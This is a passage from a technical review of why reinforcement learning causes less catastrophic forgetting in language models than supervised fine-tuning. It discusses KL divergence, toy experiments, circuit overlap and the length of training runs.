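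The results on geometry, the fifth of the seven tasks, support the same conclusion. The starting model scored 37.7%, and the two SFT models ended at 20.2% and 18.1%, even though they had trained on geometry. The model trained with GRPO scored 38.4% when it was trained to reason first, but 23.8% when Lai and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training prompts. Most of the decline may come from answering too quickly, which reinforcement learning can also teach. The ReMax model also dropped to 16.8%, so this can't be the only cause. Lai and colleagues also cite Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT can forget less when its examples include reasoning.

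Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, ask whether SFT can cause forgetting even when all of the teacher's answers are correct. They study a simple classifier, not a language model, that chooses among 12 outputs. Six outputs share one meaning and six share another, much as "4", "four" and "the answer is 4" all mean the same thing. SFT trains the classifier to copy the teacher's favourite wordings, while reinforcement learning rewards any output with the right meaning.

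The classifier outputs whichever wording has the highest score. Suppose that, for a prompt from an old task, every wording of "yes" scores 1.0, every wording of "no" scores 0.8, and "yes" is right. The teacher for the next task uses one "no" wording much more often than the others, but favours one "yes" wording only slightly. When SFT trains the classifier to copy these preferences, it also raises the scores on the old prompt, by 0.5 for the favoured "no" and 0.1 for the favoured "yes". The top scores are now 1.3 for "no" and 1.1 for "yes", so the classifier gets the old prompt wrong even though all the teacher's answers were correct.

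Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen under stated conditions, and that reinforcement learning avoids it if the classifier starts with no preference between wordings. They also simulated eight tasks in sequence at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5. When each update averaged over 10,000 fresh prompts, SFT forgot something at every learning rate and reinforcement learning forgot nothing. With 25 prompts per task and 50 random seeds, reinforcement learning also made errors, but it still forgot less than SFT at every matched learning rate.

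In the version with 10,000 prompts per update, the gap disappeared when the teacher had no preferred wordings, or when the prompts for each task averaged out to zero. SFT's errors on both old and new tasks also shrink towards zero if training runs long enough with small steps. A language model is far from this starting point because it already prefers some wordings before fine-tuning. Still, the result shows that correct examples aren't enough to prevent forgetting, and that the teacher's style can cause it without any difference in learning rate.

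### Instruction-following after reinforcement learning

Tang and colleagues report what looks like a very large gap on IFEval between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The average score fell by only 0.22 points across 11 public reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, while SFT for mathematics and coding lowered scores by 19 to 30 points.

| Group | Number of models | IFEval before | IFEval after | Change (points) |
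|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, mathematics | 8 | 71.3% | 52.7% | −18.6 |
| SFT, coding | 8 | 75.0% | 45.1% | −29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion weights | 8 | 36.8% | 37.4% | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion weights | 3 | 58.8% | 56.4% | −2.4 |

The SFT models began as ordinary instruction-tuned assistants, but all 11 reinforcement learning models began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which DeepSeek had made by SFT on the reasoning of a larger model. Much the same training had lowered the scores of the mathematics SFT group. Before reinforcement learning started, the smaller distilled models were already following barely a third of the instructions, so their scores had less room to fall. The comparison shows that reinforcement learning did little further harm to models of this kind, but it can't show what reinforcement learning would have done to the original assistants.

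Individual models also varied around the average of 0.22. One gained 6.5 points and another lost 3.5, and the ten models other than the one with the large gain lost an average of 0.9. All three of the larger models lost between two and just over three points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the sampling error on each score is around two points, and none of the individual losses is clear evidence of forgetting. But the fact that all three larger models lost points may hint at a small real effect.

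### When reinforcement learning forgets as well

The strongest counterexamples come from the experiments by Lai and colleagues. After the seven tasks, the ReMax model had lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when prompted to reason first, nearly as much as the 14.3 points lost by the model trained with SFT on all the tasks at once. When prompted to answer directly, the ReMax model gained a point. It still had the knowledge that the questions require, but reasoning before answering now hurt its performance. It also forgot less of what it learned on the seven tasks than the model trained with sequential SFT, but its average score on them was no better, apparently because it had learned less in the first place.

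GRPO had a similar problem when Lai and colleagues removed the KL penalty. They tested it on POPE, a benchmark for detecting whether a model describes things that aren't in an image. Each question is about whether a particular object is present.

| Model | POPE, reasoning first | POPE, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| SFT, tasks in sequence | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 88.5% | 84.0% |
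| GRPO without the KL penalty | 74.2% | 87.6% |

When prompted to reason first, the model trained with GRPO without the penalty lost 12.4 points, more than twice as much as the SFT model. When prompted to answer directly, it gained 5.4 points and did better than either of the other trained models. A researcher who tested only one kind of prompt could therefore conclude that reinforcement learning damages a model's general abilities or that it improves them, depending on the prompt.

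Removing the penalty hardly changed average performance on the seven tasks, which was 59.5% without it and 60.0% with it. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't the main reason GRPO preserves performance on earlier tasks. But training without it became unstable in the last three tasks, and they had to restart several times from an earlier checkpoint, so the 59.5% covers only the runs that converged. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without a penalty, but their models learned only one new task. A penalty may matter more as tasks accumulate.

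The choice of training data also affects forgetting in reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues left out every question that the model failed in all of its initial attempts, which cut total training time by about 44%. Although the model trained on fewer examples, its average drop over the seven tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, still less than half of SFT's drop.

Because Lai and colleagues ran each experiment only once, they say future work should check their findings with several random seeds. The POPE result especially needs this, because one unlucky run could account for a 12-point loss.

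Safety behaviour has had much less attention than ability, and none of these experiments measured how often a model refused dangerous requests before and after reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues tested safety after abliteration, a direct edit to the network that removes refusals, rather than after reinforcement learning. Attacks succeeded against the edited models 71% of the time, compared with 17% for the originals. Researchers could easily add a similar test before and after reinforcement learning to the benchmarks they already use. The desirable result is less obvious for safety than for mathematics or grammar because, as Lai and colleagues point out, training that preserves a model's behaviour can also preserve its biases and unsafe capabilities.

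## Why might on-policy training stay close to its starting model?

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference in forgetting with an idea they call RL's Razor. They argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new task's prompts have moved from the starting model's answers, regardless of the training method, and that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Their experiments support both claims as rough tendencies. Their theorem gives weaker support for the second claim, because ordinary policy-gradient training does not meet its conditions.

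### Forgetting in a small network

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a toy problem called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 2. This mimics language tasks, where many answers are equally right. They trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing from FashionMNIST. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

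They fine-tuned with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and with SFT on two arbitrary but correct sets of labels. One set labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other randomly labeled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. They got about 500 models per method by varying the learning rate, its schedule and the number of passes over the data, and by including checkpoints from the middle of training.

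In a plot of forgetting against forward KL on the digit pictures, the GRPO and SFT models lay on a single curve. The two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the models trained on them still fell on that curve. Other measures of change tracked forgetting less closely. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

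| Measure of change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

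The size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly, even in this tiny network. Forward KL predicts it best, but reverse KL does almost as well, so the experiment gives little evidence about which direction matters.

Many of the models are checkpoints from the same run, so they are not independent. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run, which alone would produce some correlation. But this can't explain why KL correlates with forgetting so much more strongly than weight change does, because weight change also tends to grow during a run.

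Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the update at each training step with the direction in weight space that would increase the error on clothing fastest. Updates that caused a larger KL change on the digits pointed more in that direction. This comes closer to identifying a mechanism than a correlation between finished models does, but they say they still can't explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

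### Does the pattern hold in language models?

In the language experiments, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the extra scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, found the same pattern independently. Among models trained with several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning, those with a larger KL from the starting model on new-task prompts forgot more. They also proved a bound that applies to any test with scores from 0 to 1:

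$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{starting})}\right]$$

The bound uses the KL divergence on the old test's prompts, not the new task's, so it doesn't explain the pattern that both groups observed. It is also loose. At a divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt, it allows a change of 20 points, and at 0.5 nats or more it allows any change.

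In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: instruction-following (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For each model, they averaged the drop in accuracy over tasks it had not trained on, including two safety datasets. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and with Self-SFT, which trains only on the starting model's own correct answers. For the two smallest models, they also estimated forward KL from 100 examples per task. Each cell gives the drop in points, then the KL.

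| Starting model and new task | GRPO | Self-SFT | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IFEval | 1.6 / 2.6 | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, MMLU | 0.3 / 4.1 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Countdown | −0.6 / 70.6 | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, IFEval | 0.6 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, MMLU | 0.5 / 0.4 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 |
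| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, Countdown | 0.9 / 34.9 | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six comparisons. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six. Some of these reversals are small enough to be noise, but after training on Countdown, the Qwen SFT model had a slightly smaller KL than the Self-SFT model and lost ten more points.

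Across the whole table, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52. That figure combines tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so it probably understates the relationship within any one task. The differences in scale are also a problem for the law, because a given KL value does not imply a given amount of forgetting. There was a 14-point loss on MMLU at a KL of 3.0 but no loss on Countdown at a KL of 70.6.

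KL therefore separates reinforcement learning from SFT quite reliably in these experiments, but it does not always rank one SFT model against another, so "law" seems too strong a word.

### Which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the KL small?

Shenfeld and colleagues also measured KL from the starting model in the chemistry experiment described earlier. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a much smaller KL. Since 1–0 Reinforce learns nothing from wrong answers, Shenfeld and colleagues reject Lai and colleagues' explanation that wrong answers are what protect old abilities.

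Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. They compared it with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. On Countdown, the 8-billion-weight Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, and neither method lowered the model's average on the other tasks. With SFT, the model gained 25.5 points on Countdown, but its average on the other tasks fell by 36.4. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

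If KL determines how much a model forgets, SFT with the right labels should forget as little as reinforcement learning, or less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit problem, where they could calculate the always-correct labels closest to the starting network's outputs. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the network's ability with clothing than GRPO did, and had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting of any method. The SFT model mentioned earlier that matched its reinforcement-learned teacher also came from the digit problem.

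These two results are the strongest evidence that what a model learns to output matters more than the loss function, but they come from a network with ten possible outputs. A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the oracle labels this way.

### The smallest possible change

The oracle labels have a simple form. For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$, and let $S$ be the set of right answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma about rejection sampling, which means sampling from the model and discarding the wrong answers. Of all the distributions that contain only right answers, the one this produces has the least reverse KL from the starting model. To see why, take any distribution $q$ that contains only right answers. Its reverse KL splits into two parts:

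$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

Here $p(\cdot|S)$ is the starting distribution restricted to the correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1, and $p(S)$ is the starting model's success rate. The choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $q$ equals $p(\cdot|S)$. The minimum reverse KL is therefore $-\ln p(S)$.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt. Two are wrong, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and two are right, with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the right ones at 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as before. The reverse KL is

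$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.15} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05} = \ln 5 \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

If a developer instead trains the model to give only the rarer right answer, perhaps to match a teacher model, the trained model moves $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.00$ nats from its starting point. That is almost twice as far as the other model moved, though both are always right.

For any training method, the minimum KL divergence needed to reach perfect accuracy on a prompt depends only on the model's starting success rate, so a KL-minimal solution can still be a large change. The minimum is 0.11 nats if the model was already right 90% of the time, and 6.9 nats if it was right once in a thousand attempts.

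On-policy sampling also tends to avoid updates on the prompts that would require the largest change to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt, so if the only right answer has probability 0.001, about 94% of these groups of 64 don't contain it and add nothing to the update. SFT pushes the model towards a right answer every time. Part of the low average KL in reinforcement learning could come from prompts that the model never learned to solve.

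### Does policy-gradient training find the minimum?

Shenfeld and colleagues go further than the lemma and state a theorem about where training ends up. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, policy gradient converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always right, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent. Their proof treats training as a repeated two-part procedure:

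1. Take the current policy and discard its wrong answers.
2. Fit the model to what remains, as closely as the model allows.

The theorem holds if the fit is exact in every round, or if the errors shrink so fast that their sum is finite. It also requires $\Pi$ to be an exponential family, a condition that Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks do not generally meet. Two further conditions conflict if we read them literally. Every policy in the family must give every answer some probability, and the family must include a policy that is always right. A policy that is always right gives wrong answers zero probability, so the theorem can only describe a limit that training approaches.

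The assumption about fitting matters more. A real policy-gradient update takes one small step towards the filtered answers and then samples again, and many such steps may not produce the same policy as full fits. We can check this in the four-answer example with our own calculation, which is not in their paper.

Give each answer a score $z_y$ and let the probabilities be $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, with nothing shared between answers. This is a tabular softmax policy. Let $J$ be the success rate and $r(y)$ the reward, 1 or 0. Plain gradient ascent on $J$ changes the scores at the rate

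$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ gives a likelier answer a larger push. For the two right answers $a$ and $b$, starting at 0.15 and 0.05, the ratio therefore changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \big(\pi(a) - \pi(b)\big)(1 - J)$$

The right side is positive as long as $a$ is likelier than $b$, so the ratio of $a$'s probability to $b$'s keeps growing. The growth slows as the success rate $J$ rises. Late in training, the remaining error $1 - J$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, and because the sum of $1/t$ over time has no upper limit, neither does the ratio. All the probability therefore ends up on $a$, at a reverse KL of $\ln(1/0.15) \approx 1.90$ nats rather than 1.61.

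Solving the equations for this example shows that most of the concentration happens early. The ratio starts at 3 to 1 and rises to about 23 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time and about 112 to 1 when it is right 99% of the time.

The theorem's allowance for imperfect fits does not cover this case. The error in each round is roughly the fraction of answers that are still wrong, which falls like $1/t$, so the sum of the errors diverges.

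Natural gradient ascent behaves as the theorem predicts. It rescales each step by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which removes the factor $\pi(y)$ and leaves $dz_y/dt = r(y) - J$. The logits of both right answers now rise at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1 and the policy converges to 0.75 and 0.25.

Language models are not trained with either method. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, one weight affects many answers, and every update uses a finite sample. We can't infer from the calculation what GRPO does to a language model, but it shows that policy gradient alone does not guarantee a KL-minimal solution. The digit experiment is consistent with this, because the oracle labels could not have improved much on GRPO if GRPO had already found the minimum.

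Khan and colleagues give some evidence from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they trained on competition mathematics. They sampled many answers per problem before and after training and measured the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they vary more. Entropy fell from 2.45 to 1.35 with GRPO and to 0.85 with SFT, and the two methods reached similar accuracy. Some drop in entropy is inevitable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers.

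A KL penalty changes which policy is best. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is the starting policy with the probability of every right answer multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. The two right answers in the example keep their 3-to-1 ratio because both get the same factor. Training on this objective is exactly equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the best policy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* warns that this equivalence requires the penalty and so does not apply to all RLVR results. The main experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues had no penalty.

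### The two directions of KL

The theorem concerns reverse KL, but the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL. This mismatch matters less than it might seem because, for any fixed success rate below 100%, the same policy minimises both. That policy multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another, so the proportions within each group don't change.

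The table extends the example to policies that are right about 99% of the time. The last row shows the case where SFT puts 99% of the probability on the rarer right answer and leaves the other three answers in their original proportions.

| Policy | Likelier right answer | Rarer right answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-minimal (natural gradient) | 0.743 | 0.248 | 1.54 | 3.19 |
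| Plain gradient ascent | 0.981 | 0.009 | 1.78 | 3.33 |
| SFT on the rarer answer | 0.002 | 0.990 | 2.91 | 4.18 |

Both directions of KL rank the policies in the same order, which may be why both predicted forgetting well in the digit problem. But forward KL depends heavily on how completely training has removed wrong answers. If the KL-minimal policy is right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, its reverse KL barely changes, while its forward KL rises from 3.19 to 5.03. At 100%, its forward KL is infinite. Forgetting can't grow without limit, so its relationship with forward KL must fail at some point as accuracy approaches 100%.

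### Why fresh samples matter

If a model could represent any distribution, the theorem's procedure would finish in one round. Developers would sample from the starting model, discard the wrong answers and fit the model to the rest. This one-round procedure is Self-SFT, and Chen and colleagues found that it causes a lot of forgetting. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and 0.3 with GRPO.

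A likely reason Self-SFT moves further from its starting model is that it trains on a few fixed answers rather than the whole distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. If one of these is 200 tokens long and the starting model gave each token a probability of 0.8, the probability of that exact answer is $0.8^{200}$. A model that learns to give it every time has a KL divergence of about 45 nats from the starting model on that prompt. If the starting model was right half the time, always answering correctly requires a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Two passes through the data won't make the model memorise the answers completely, but they push it in that direction. On-policy training draws new samples as the model changes, so it doesn't repeatedly reinforce the same wording.

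Sampling new answers from the model only occasionally seems to be enough to keep forgetting low. Chen and colleagues tried Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data and trains on the correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss. In two Qwen models, it matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task and caused little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

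Cutting Self-SFT's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes. This is some evidence against the claim that SFT forgets more only because developers run it with larger steps.

Khan and colleagues tried a method that is further from on-policy. They ran ordinary SFT, saved ten checkpoints along the way, and sampled answers from each. Then they returned to the starting model and trained it on a mixture of these answers, with the original reference answers making up a quarter. They call the method Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, or TMS, and it uses no reward at all. For Qwen 2.5 3B, they report these scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training data:

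| Model | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 42.7% |
| Self-SFT | 51.8% |
| TMS | 79.2% |
| GRPO | 80.2% |

TMS never samples from the model it is training, so strict on-policy sampling can't be necessary for low forgetting. Training on a varied set of answers that the model could plausibly have given seems to limit forgetting almost as well.

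Their explanation is that SFT trains a changing model on fixed answers, and that the growing mismatch between the two causes the forgetting. Their evidence is a run in which the loss on held-out examples fell until step 1,000 and then rose. But by step 1,000 the model's ARC-Challenge score had already dropped from 66.9% to 52.3%, about two-thirds of its total decline, so most of the forgetting happened while the mismatch, by their measure, was still shrinking.

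*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting in SFT to "confident conflicts", places where the model assigns nearly all its probability to one token but the example answer has another. Answers that the model wrote itself rarely contain such tokens. In a pilot study, excluding the conflicting tokens from the loss nearly eliminated forgetting.

The paper attributes the damage to the very large gradients these tokens produce, which is probably only part of the reason. Suppose the model gives 0.99 to its favourite token and 0.001 to the one in the example. The gradient on the output scores is then only about one and a half times as large as it would be if the model had spread its probability evenly over ten tokens including the right one. The difference in KL is larger. Making the example's token certain moves the model by 6.9 nats in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so the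 first takes many more steps in the same direction. On this reading, confident conflicts are the tokens where SFT moves the model furthest in KL, and the token-level account agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' account.

### When on-policy training would not help

Experiments show that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, although the usual intuition about KL suggests the opposite. SFT minimises forward KL from the target to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything that the target does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which lets the model settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest. Chen and colleagues built a simulation to explain why the experiments contradict this intuition.

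They represented the ideal model as a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model being trained was a single bell curve on the old peak, reinforcement learning forgot more than SFT, as the usual intuition predicts. By the time each method had covered 90% of the new peak, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. Both forgot because they had to move their only peak to the new task.

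They then gave the model two peaks of its own, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one partway towards the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the smaller peak and left the larger one almost unchanged. SFT first stretched the smaller peak towards the target, then moved probability from the larger one, and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but SFT then failed to learn the new task.

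The two-peak model is more realistic, since a language model already does many different things. But the protection against forgetting depended on having a peak close enough to the new task. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the smaller peak and its target from 4 to 6 units, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting. This is consistent with the lemma, which implies that a task on which the model almost never succeeds has a large minimum KL.

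### A model that moved further and forgot less

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case that goes against the KL account. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues. The Dr. GRPO model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its outputs had a larger KL from the starting model.

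They propose that preserving internal circuits, the sets of attention heads a model relies on for a task, matters more than preserving outputs. To find a circuit, they replaced the activity of individual heads with the activity those heads produced on an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped, and searched for a small set of heads that could change the model's answer. They did this separately for each model.

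| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the starting model's circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 | – |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% |

The model has only 576 attention heads, so these circuits are not very selective. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the starting model's circuit, and a random set of 296 about 51%. The circuit after reinforcement learning overlaps with the original clearly more than chance would predict, while the SFT circuit's overlap is barely above chance. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how much two circuits found in the same model overlap, which we would need to know to interpret this difference.

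The evidence against the KL account is also weaker than it first seems. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task's prompts, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues define it on the old benchmarks and report no KL values. A model can also reword its answers on an old benchmark, which raises KL, without getting more of them wrong.

According to their description of the method, the reinforcement learning also began from the SFT model. If so, the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and the larger KL of the second model may include movement that SFT caused. However, one of their charts shows both methods starting with 100% of the original circuit, which would mean that reinforcement learning began from the original model. If the written description is right, the finding is surprising, because reinforcement learning would have restored abilities and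 circuit heads that SFT had just disrupted. They suggest that continued reinforcement learning can recover disrupted parts of a circuit, since the share of the circuit kept rose from 69.8% after one pass to 72.5% after two in the runs they tracked over time. That rise is about eight heads in a single model.

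## Do these effects hold when the training is much longer?

Most results on sparsity and forgetting come from small models trained for a few hundred steps. Longer training changes more weights, and many small steps can add up to a large change. Studies of longer runs and harder tasks found models drifting in ways the reward does not measure, such as the length and wording of their reasoning. Outside researchers cannot measure these effects in the largest runs because developers keep the weights private.

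### How long the experiments ran

The amount of training in one step varies between runs. In the standard run by Zhu and colleagues, each step made four weight updates. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for only 90 steps, but each step used 2,880 attempts at tasks that could take 50 rounds of action, for a total of about 259,000 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a small model for 600 steps. The table compares these runs with three whose figures were used in the sparsity counts.

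| Run | Starting model | Weights | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run, Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 320 steps |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B after SFT | 7 billion | at most about 400 steps |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 billion | 600 steps |
| Pu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, already post-trained | 14 billion | 90 steps, 259,000 attempts |
| NV-ProRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | over 3,000 steps |
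| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 base | 671 billion | over 8,000 steps, 5.3 million answers |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the only one that started from a base model. It also trained on about 20 times as many answers as the agent.

Developers of the strongest models have probably trained for much longer than this. Zhu and colleagues, citing xAI, say that reinforcement learning takes substantial compute, especially compared with SFT. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, credit the recent gains in reasoning mainly to scaling up reinforcement learning. Neither paper gives a compute figure that we could convert into a number of steps.

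A run can also use extra compute for more steps, more answers per step, longer answers or a larger model. More answers per step make each gradient less noisy. Under AdamW, less noisy gradients give larger steps that cancel each other less, so a run could move the model further in the same number of steps.

### Sparsity against length

In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first and then more slowly, until it seemed to settle at around 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that additional training lowers this share mostly early on. Their main evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME.

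They also consider that all the models they studied may have been severely undertrained, in which case the sparsity would disappear with much more training. They think this is unlikely because the reinforcement learning literature warns against overtraining. But that warning is about overfitting, and a developer who keeps adding new tasks can train for much longer with less risk of it.

The curve could also have levelled off because the learning rate shrank during the run, leaving later steps too small to change many stored weights. Du and colleagues found that a shrinking learning rate had stalled progress in one of their runs, and scores rose again when they restarted the run at a constant rate. The PRIME curve alone can't show whether the weights had settled or the steps had become too small.

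The DeepSeek-R1-Zero figure is weaker evidence than it looks because DeepSeek released most of the weights in FP8, an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits. Neighbouring FP8 values are about 16 times as far apart as neighbouring bfloat16 values, so a weight has to move much further before its stored value changes. Mukherjee and colleagues say that all the models they compared were in bfloat16, but converting FP8 values to bfloat16 can't recover changes that FP8 had already rounded away.

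The reported FP8 figure of 86% unchanged weights doesn't show that sparsity survives 8,000 steps, because it fits two very different cases. In the first, training moves every weight by 14% of the gap between neighbouring FP8 values. If each weight starts at a random point in its rounding interval, about 14% of the weights cross a boundary and change in FP8. The same movement is more than twice the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, so every weight stored in that format would change. In the second case, training moves 14% of the weights a long way and leaves the rest exactly where they were, so a bfloat16 count would also find 86% unchanged.

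The runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B give a clearer comparison, because Zhu and colleagues counted them all in the same way. Three runs on mathematics or code left 53.8%, 52.5% and 45.5% of the weights unchanged. The two versions of NV-ProRL, which they note for their long training, left 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged. The long runs changed a little over 60% of the weights, and the other three changed about half.

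Length may not be the only cause of this difference. NV-ProRL also trained on a wider mix of tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and the paper gives no step counts for the other three models. But the share of changed weights also grew during a single run.

The share of unchanged weights would decline to some extent in a longer run even if the updates were pure noise. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.01 that moves at random has about a 60% chance of ending up with the same stored value after 1,280 updates. That chance falls to about 21% after ten times as many updates and about 7% after a hundred times as many. The share of unchanged weights therefore depends on the run's length and learning rate as well as on the method, and for a very long run it would probably be low whatever the model had learned.

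Other measures may still show little change after long training. Zhu and colleagues compared singular values before and after a long run of this kind on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and the largest singular values and their directions had barely changed. They found the same in six models trained as agents on tasks such as web research and software repair. As noted earlier, these results lack a comparison with a random change of the same size, but they suggest that a run of thousands of steps can leave the main structure of the matrices in place.

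### Why small steps can add up

The KL limit that Zhu and colleagues derive restricts how far a single step can move the model. Each step is measured from the model's current position, so the limit does not restrict how far the model can end up from where it started.

The small-step approximation shows how much this matters. If training makes $n$ steps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, each with a KL divergence of $k$, and the curvature $F$ stays the same, the total is

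$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)^\top F\,\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big) = k\,\big[\,n + n(n-1)\rho\,\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the average alignment between pairs of steps, measured using $F$. It is 1 if all the steps point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The table uses a limit of 0.0001 nats per step.

| Alignment between steps | KL after 1,000 steps | KL after 8,000 steps |
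|---|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | 0.1 nats | 0.8 nats |
| 0.01 | 1.1 nats | 65 nats |
| 1 (same direction) | 100 nats | 6,400 nats |

The larger values are far outside the range where the approximation is accurate, so they show only that the model could end up far from where it started. The middle row is the most informative, because an alignment of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any pair of steps, yet over 8,000 steps it makes the difference between a small change and a very large one. Small individual steps are therefore weak evidence that the whole run changes the model only slightly. Divergences of tens of nats have occurred in practice, for example in the GRPO models that Chen and colleagues trained on Countdown.

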